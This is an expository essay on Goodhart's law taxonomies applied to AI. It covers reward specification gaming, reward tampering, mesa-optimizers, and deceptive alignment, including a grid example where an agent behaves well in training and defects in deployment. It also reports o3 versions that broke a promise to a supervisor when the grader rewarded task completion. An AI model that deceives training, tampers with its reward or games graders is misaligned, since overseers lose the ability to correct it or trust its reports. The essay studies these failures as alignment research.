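Manheim and Garrabrant claim that the correlation starts at zero for normal X with any mean μ, and Manheim repeats this in the multi-agent paper. Because W is independent of X here, the claim is true only if μ = 0. If X has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, W and W × X have a correlation of 0.71 before the regulator acts. The mechanism still works when μ is not 0, but the agent's metric is then useful to the agent even without the regulator, so a regulator who finds such a correlation can't assume that their own selection created it.

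### Remedies against other agents

The obvious remedy is to keep the proxy secret, since the agent in the model must know U to choose a metric that exploits X. Garrabrant thought this might work with employees but probably not with a superintelligent adversary. Even a less capable agent may be able to work out the proxy. Manheim cites research on "stealing" a machine-learning model, in which an attacker learns enough about it to evade or exploit it. Secrecy also works better against misalignment than against cobra effects, because people can't respond to an incentive if they don't know what it rewards.

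Garrabrant's other idea was to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have little control over the result. Suppose someone wants a plan for reaching Mars. In a complicated search for a good plan, an adversary might propose building a superintelligence that gets people to Mars but also kills them. If the only criterion is speed, that plan may lose to a faster one without the harmful addition. But the fastest plan might accelerate too hard for any passenger to survive. Garrabrant expected this kind of extremal failure and stressed that the idea was the best available but still not a good one.

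The idea also conflicts with the usual remedy for extremal failure, which is to optimize less. Manheim also points out that quantilization, one way to do this, can keep a system from exploiting others or from overoptimizing by accident, but does not protect it from agents that exploit it. In the Campbell's law model, for example, the agent has already changed which cases the regulator sees, so a random choice among the high scorers would still favour W.

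Formal safety guarantees can help where people understand the system very well. Manheim's example is a model of safe behaviour for self-driving cars, which relies on the well-understood physics of avoiding collisions. Few of the settings in which people game measures are understood that well. Human oversight is possible in more of them, but Manheim thought it unlikely to prevent exploitation any better than people already can.

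### Is "adversarial" one type?

The essay that questioned the regressional type also criticized the adversarial type as too broad. Its second objection was that adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents, whereas regressional and extremal failure, and perhaps causal failure, are defined in terms of statistics. Mixing two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap or that they cover everything. By the time of writing, the essay's author cared less about this second objection and doubted that any single formalism would do better.

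The essay suggested narrowing the category by looking at how an incentive goes wrong. The incentive may give its highest reward to the wrong outcome, or it may reward the right outcome most but encourage small changes in the wrong direction. For example, if the tax on a person's whole income jumps from 10% to 15% above a threshold, someone just below the threshold has a reason not to earn a little more.

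It is also unclear which failures count as adversarial. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes how hard it is to classify failures that involve power. People may deceive someone powerful, which is plainly adversarial, but they may also give way more often in arguments without being hostile. If an adversary is any agent that has a different goal and responds to the proxy, people who give way to protect their jobs count as adversaries. The label is then of little use in choosing a remedy, because measures against liars won't help with people who are merely cautious.

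Manheim agreed that the original treatment was insufficient. In *Some Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* he listed five kinds of failure, hoping that they covered everything without overlapping but unsure that they did. The multi-agent paper defines them more formally:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | The combined actions of several agents push a system into a failure that at least one of them didn't expect | Fleets in separate regions together overfish one population |
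| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend so much on competing for grants that less research gets done |
| Adversarial optimization | An agent exploits the errors in another's model | Traders move a price to trick others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An agent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Sellers post false reviews |
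| Goal co-option | An agent controls a system that another relies on and changes its goal, data or output | An attacker changes the labels in training data |

Only the last three involve an opponent. In Manheim's model of accidental steering, the agents' combined effort harms the goal once it passes a threshold. Suppose ten fleets share a fish population that collapses if the total catch exceeds 100 tonnes. If each fleet goes from catching nine tonnes to eleven, the fishery is destroyed, although every fleet sees only a small increase in its own catch. Manheim's real example is two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

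Manheim replied to the essay that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The fishery is an extremal failure with a change in regime, the surgeons make regressional failure worse, and the cobra breeders manipulate a metric. On this view, "adversarial" describes who or what brought the failure about, while the other three names describe what happened to the relation between the proxy and the goal. A regulator should therefore record both. The surgeons' case is regressional and adversarial, so it needs both a proxy that adjusts for patients' health and a change in how the hospital pays.

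The reduction works less well for goal co-option. An attacker who intercepts and alters a system's output doesn't change the relation between the proxy and the goal, and the system may have optimized a good proxy. A better proxy would not prevent this security failure.

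## Classifying failures of rewards and learned goals in AI systems

Training an AI system can involve two proxies. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward that stands in for what they want. The trained model may then pursue a goal that is only a proxy for that reward. Goodhart failures can occur with either proxy.

### The reward as a proxy

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from an existing scheme with three descriptions of an agent's objective: what the designers wish for, what they state, and what an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. They add two intermediate descriptions, which leaves four gaps where something can go wrong:

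| Gap | Problem | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|
| Between the designers' wishes and the best reward function their formalism allows | Choice of formalism | Regressional |
| Between that reward function and the one they state | Specification gaming, side effects | Extremal |
| Between the stated reward and the code that implements it | Reward tampering | Causal |
| Between the code and the agent's behaviour | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None directly |

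The first gap exists because designers have to write the reward in a formal language. If a delivery robot's reward can depend only on its position and the time, even the best such reward will not account for whether the robot drives considerately. The behaviour with the highest reward will therefore usually differ somewhat from the behaviour the designers most want.

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent earns reward by hitting blocks. Following the racetrack is a local maximum, so small departures from it lower the reward, but the agent earns more by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal failure with a change in regime, because the reward was correlated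 with racing only for the kind of behaviour its designers had in mind.

A side effect is damage that the reward ignores, as when a robot breaks a vase on its way across a room. The intended behaviour earns the maximum reward, but so do many other behaviours. If the room contains ten vases, all 1,024 combinations of broken and intact vases earn the same reward, and only one leaves every vase whole. Krakovna and Kumar classify side effects as extremal failure through model insufficiency.

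The extremal label suits the boat example better than the vase example, because the circling boat gets an unusually high score, while the clumsy robot gets only the score a careful one would. The robot's mistake is closer to that of the regulator who got rid of the birds, which Manheim treated as a causal failure.

In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Krakovna and Kumar's example is an environment called Rocks and Diamonds, where the goal V is the number of diamonds the agent delivers to a certain area. Delivering diamonds raises the reward U, but the agent can also change the reward function so that it pays for rocks. With W as the setting of the reward function, the causal structure is

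V → U ← W.

The agent raises U through W without changing V, like the teacher who alters grades. W could also be the human feedback the agent learns from, how its sensors work, or the status of a shutdown button. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models in controlled environments can learn to manipulate an exposed score field, among other shortcuts. In some cases the usual performance score stayed the same or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed it.

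Classifying a failure matters because different types have different remedies. Krakovna and Kumar recommend taking the reward less literally to prevent specification gaming and side effects. This can be done by using quantilization, penalizing large impacts on the world or keeping the agent from extrapolating the reward to unfamiliar situations. They recommend preventing tampering by changing the causal structure so that the agent gains nothing from it. For example, an agent could choose actions based on whether an overseer would approve of them, instead of how much reward they will lead to.

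Krakovna and Kumar were unsure about two parts of the mapping. The first was the border between regressional and extremal failure. A poor formalism can depart systematically from the designers' wishes, so the best available reward may fail badly at the extremes, like the straight line fitted to a curved goal. The second was where to place adversarial failure. An adversary can exploit any difference between goal and reward, so this type could appear in any of the first three gaps. Krakovna had first grouped it with problems such as tampering, but later decided this was wrong.

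### Objectives that arise in training

The fourth gap can also contain a second proxy. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how one could arise. Training searches for model parameters θ that score well on a base objective, such as the expected reward. The search may find a model that itself searches, for instance by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that does best on some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call this model a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. If the model plans perfectly, then

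θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here π_θ is the model's behaviour. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through this behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour during training get the same score.

Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well in training. They will behave differently only when they meet a blue door or a red object that isn't a door. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

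"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives several reasons to expect a trained system to learn a proxy instead of the intended objective. Many wrong objectives may fit the training data, and some of them will be simpler than the right one. A proxy can also save computation. For example, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people mostly care about things like food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

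Hubinger and colleagues distinguish inner alignment, the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, from outer alignment, the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers want. In a comment on the mapping, Hubinger suggested that inner alignment covers everything that goes wrong after the designers have stated the reward. Krakovna agreed about mesa-optimizers but would count tampering as an outer alignment problem, because it comes from flaws in how the designers implemented the base objective.

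The table lists the main kinds of pseudo-alignment and the Goodhart types that Krakovna and Kumar assign to them. At this level, the base objective is the goal and the mesa-objective is the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues describe the robots in the middle three rows, and the other two rows extend the example.

| Alignment | What the cleaning robot pursues | Why it cleans in training | What goes wrong later | Goodhart type |
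|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Cleanliness, which it represents imperfectly | Its objective is nearly right | The errors start to matter | Regressional |
| Side-effect | The number of times it sweeps a dusty floor | Sweeping cleans the floor | It scatters the dust and sweeps again | Extremal |
| Instrumental | The amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | It vacuums the soil in a potted plant | Causal |
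| Suboptimality | The smallest possible amount of stuff in existence | It wrongly thinks that cleaning destroys dirt | It discovers the mistake | None |
| Deceptive | Some unrelated goal | A low score would cause training to change its objective | It stops once training can no longer do so | Adversarial |

### Do the labels fit?

Hubinger and colleagues draw causal graphs for some of these cases, which readers can use to check the mapping. In instrumental alignment, the goal causes the proxy because cleaning the floor (V) puts dust in the vacuum cleaner (U). The potted plant (W) is another cause of U, so the graph becomes V → U ← W. Reward tampering has the same graph, so the causal label fits well.

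In side-effect alignment, the proxy causes the goal, as when sweeping makes the floor clean. The later failure, in which the robot scatters dust so that it can keep sweeping, could be called extremal. An ordinary floor has only so much dust, so the robot can reach a very high number of sweeps only if something puts the dust back, which never happened in training. But scattering dust is also an intervention, and the failure would disappear if the robot could only choose which dusty floors to sweep. By the first diagnostic question, then, the failure is causal.

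The graphs can't settle this, because they show why the proxy and the goal rose together in training but not what will later separate them. In the general case, which Krakovna and Kumar don't name, some variable X raises both. Side-effect alignment is the special case where X is the proxy itself, and instrumental alignment is the one where X is the goal.

Approximate alignment has the same difficulty as the choice of formalism. If the errors in the robot's representation of cleanliness behave like random noise, the failure is regressional. If the robot can't represent some aspect of cleanliness at all, optimizing hard for its objective may lead it to states where the error is large, which would be an extremal failure.

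Suboptimality alignment has no counterpart in the mapping. The robot whose objective is for less stuff to exist cleans because of a mistake in its reasoning, and it fails when its knowledge improves. Its behavior changes even though its objective does not, so tests of an early version may not predict how a better-informed one will behave. Hubinger and colleagues also give an example that looks more like extremal failure, in which a simple strategy serves both the mesa-objective and the base objective, but a more complicated one serves only the mesa-objective. The model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy.

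### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as a form of instrumental alignment, so it should be causal as well as adversarial under Krakovna and Kumar's mapping. A small example in the 2019 paper helps explain the overlap.

An agent starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes, followed by three deployment episodes. If the agent goes to B during training, the training process changes its objective to A. The agent knows all this. The table compares its two main options with an agent that really does pursue A:

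| Policy | Reaches A in training | Reaches A in deployment | Total visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue A | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Go to B immediately | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Go to A in training, then to B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 3 |

Under the deceptive policy, the agent visits B three times instead of once. It also gets a perfect training score, so the score can't distinguish it from an agent that pursues A. The agent that goes to B immediately does worse in training but much better in deployment, because its bad behaviour leads the training process to correct it.

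In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment an instance of adversarial Goodhart. The training process is the regulator, training performance is its proxy, deployment performance is its goal, and the mesa-optimizer is the agent with a different goal. On this reading, the proxy U is the number of visits to A in training. On the instrumental reading, the proxy is the mesa-objective, visits to B, and going to A in training is a way to get more visits to B. The two readings are compatible, but they use "proxy" for different quantities. The mapping uses one meaning in its causal entry and the other in its adversarial entry. The mixed definitions that *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticized therefore produce two labels for one failure here.

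Garrabrant, a co-author of the 2019 paper, gave much the same account in 2017 of the treacherous turn, Nick Bostrom's term for an AI cooperating while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong enough. In Garrabrant's version, the goal V is for the AI to serve people permanently, and W stands for the AI's own plans. The proxy U is good behaviour during training, when the AI does not yet have enough power to seize control. Gaining that power has the same role here as the end of training has in the grid.

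The grid shows that deception can benefit an agent, but not that deception is likely. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for it. The agent's objective must extend beyond the current round of training, or the agent would go to B immediately. The agent must also have some idea of what the base objective is and that training selects for it. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end, since otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting.

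Manheim has suggested another way to classify failures of mesa-optimizers, though he stressed that he was very unsure of it. A mesa-superoptimizer finds ways around the base optimizer's less capable model of the world. A mesa-suboptimizer has a simpler model than the base optimizer and makes a Goodhart error that the base optimizer could have avoided, for instance by treating some influence as constant after it has begun to change. A mesa-transoptimizer has a different goal or a different model. In an example from the discussion of his post, two systems both control "temperature", but one uses a thermometer on the wall and the other uses one on the floor, so one thermometer can show success when the other does not.

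This division is based on which agent knows more and what each agent wants, so it complements the Goodhart types. For example, a superoptimizer might exploit extremal or causal weaknesses. Despite the similar names, a mesa-suboptimizer fails because of its limitations, whereas a suboptimality-aligned mesa-optimizer behaves well because of them.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have since looked for one learned proxy, the approval of the grader that scores a model's answers. In training, a model that pursues this approval usually behaves like one that pursues what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

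They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards some feature f and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. For the other copy they reversed the preferences. The measure is

rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other authority prefers it.

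A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The second authority is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share that taste and adopt the feature to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a clear rise on some tests and mixed results on others.

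They then set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

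The method also gave sensible results on models whose training history was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, this version's average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, rose from 2 to 15 points after similar training.

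These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks the grader rewards. Differences between the sets of documents might favour one authority, but they can't explain the rise from early to late versions, which were given the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that this did not account for the rise. Still, the rise was seen in a single training run and mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training may have changed more than the models' beliefs.

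The experiment doesn't determine which Goodhart type is present. If a model values the grader's approval for its own sake, its learned goal is close to the base objective, and the main failure is that the reward is a poor proxy for what the developers want. If the model instead seeks approval to avoid modification and pursue something else later, the failure is deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish these motives. The measure also doesn't show that the models search internally for ways to achieve an objective, as mesa-optimizers do by definition.

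An agent can game its reward without being reward-seeking in their sense. They exclude the circling boat because it can collect points without representing a grader. Learned proxies other than reward are also worth looking for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some related motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking.

### When the labels change meaning

The mapping is harder to use because later authors define the types differently. Belenky and colleagues call a failure regressional when the correlation between proxy and goal degrades under optimization pressure. This definition fits normal noise, but it could also describe the early stages of extremal failure, so a regulator can't conclude from the label that choosing the highest score is safe.

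They define extremal failure as worse results once optimization passes some threshold. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so it could include heavy-tailed noise, or tampering that begins only when an agent becomes capable enough. Their causal type requires the proxy and the goal to share a cause. Read strictly, this excludes Krakovna and Kumar's main example, Rocks and Diamonds, where the goal itself causes the reward. Their adversarial type covers any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, without mentioning a second agent, so the circling boat could count as adversarial, although Krakovna and Kumar call it extremal. Counts of each type from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers share definitions.

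Krakovna still endorsed the mapping when she later looked back on it. Writing it had clarified the concepts for her, and the parts she had trouble matching were usually the ones that confused her most. She had hoped readers would propose other ways to match the two schemes, but few commented. She concluded that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought.
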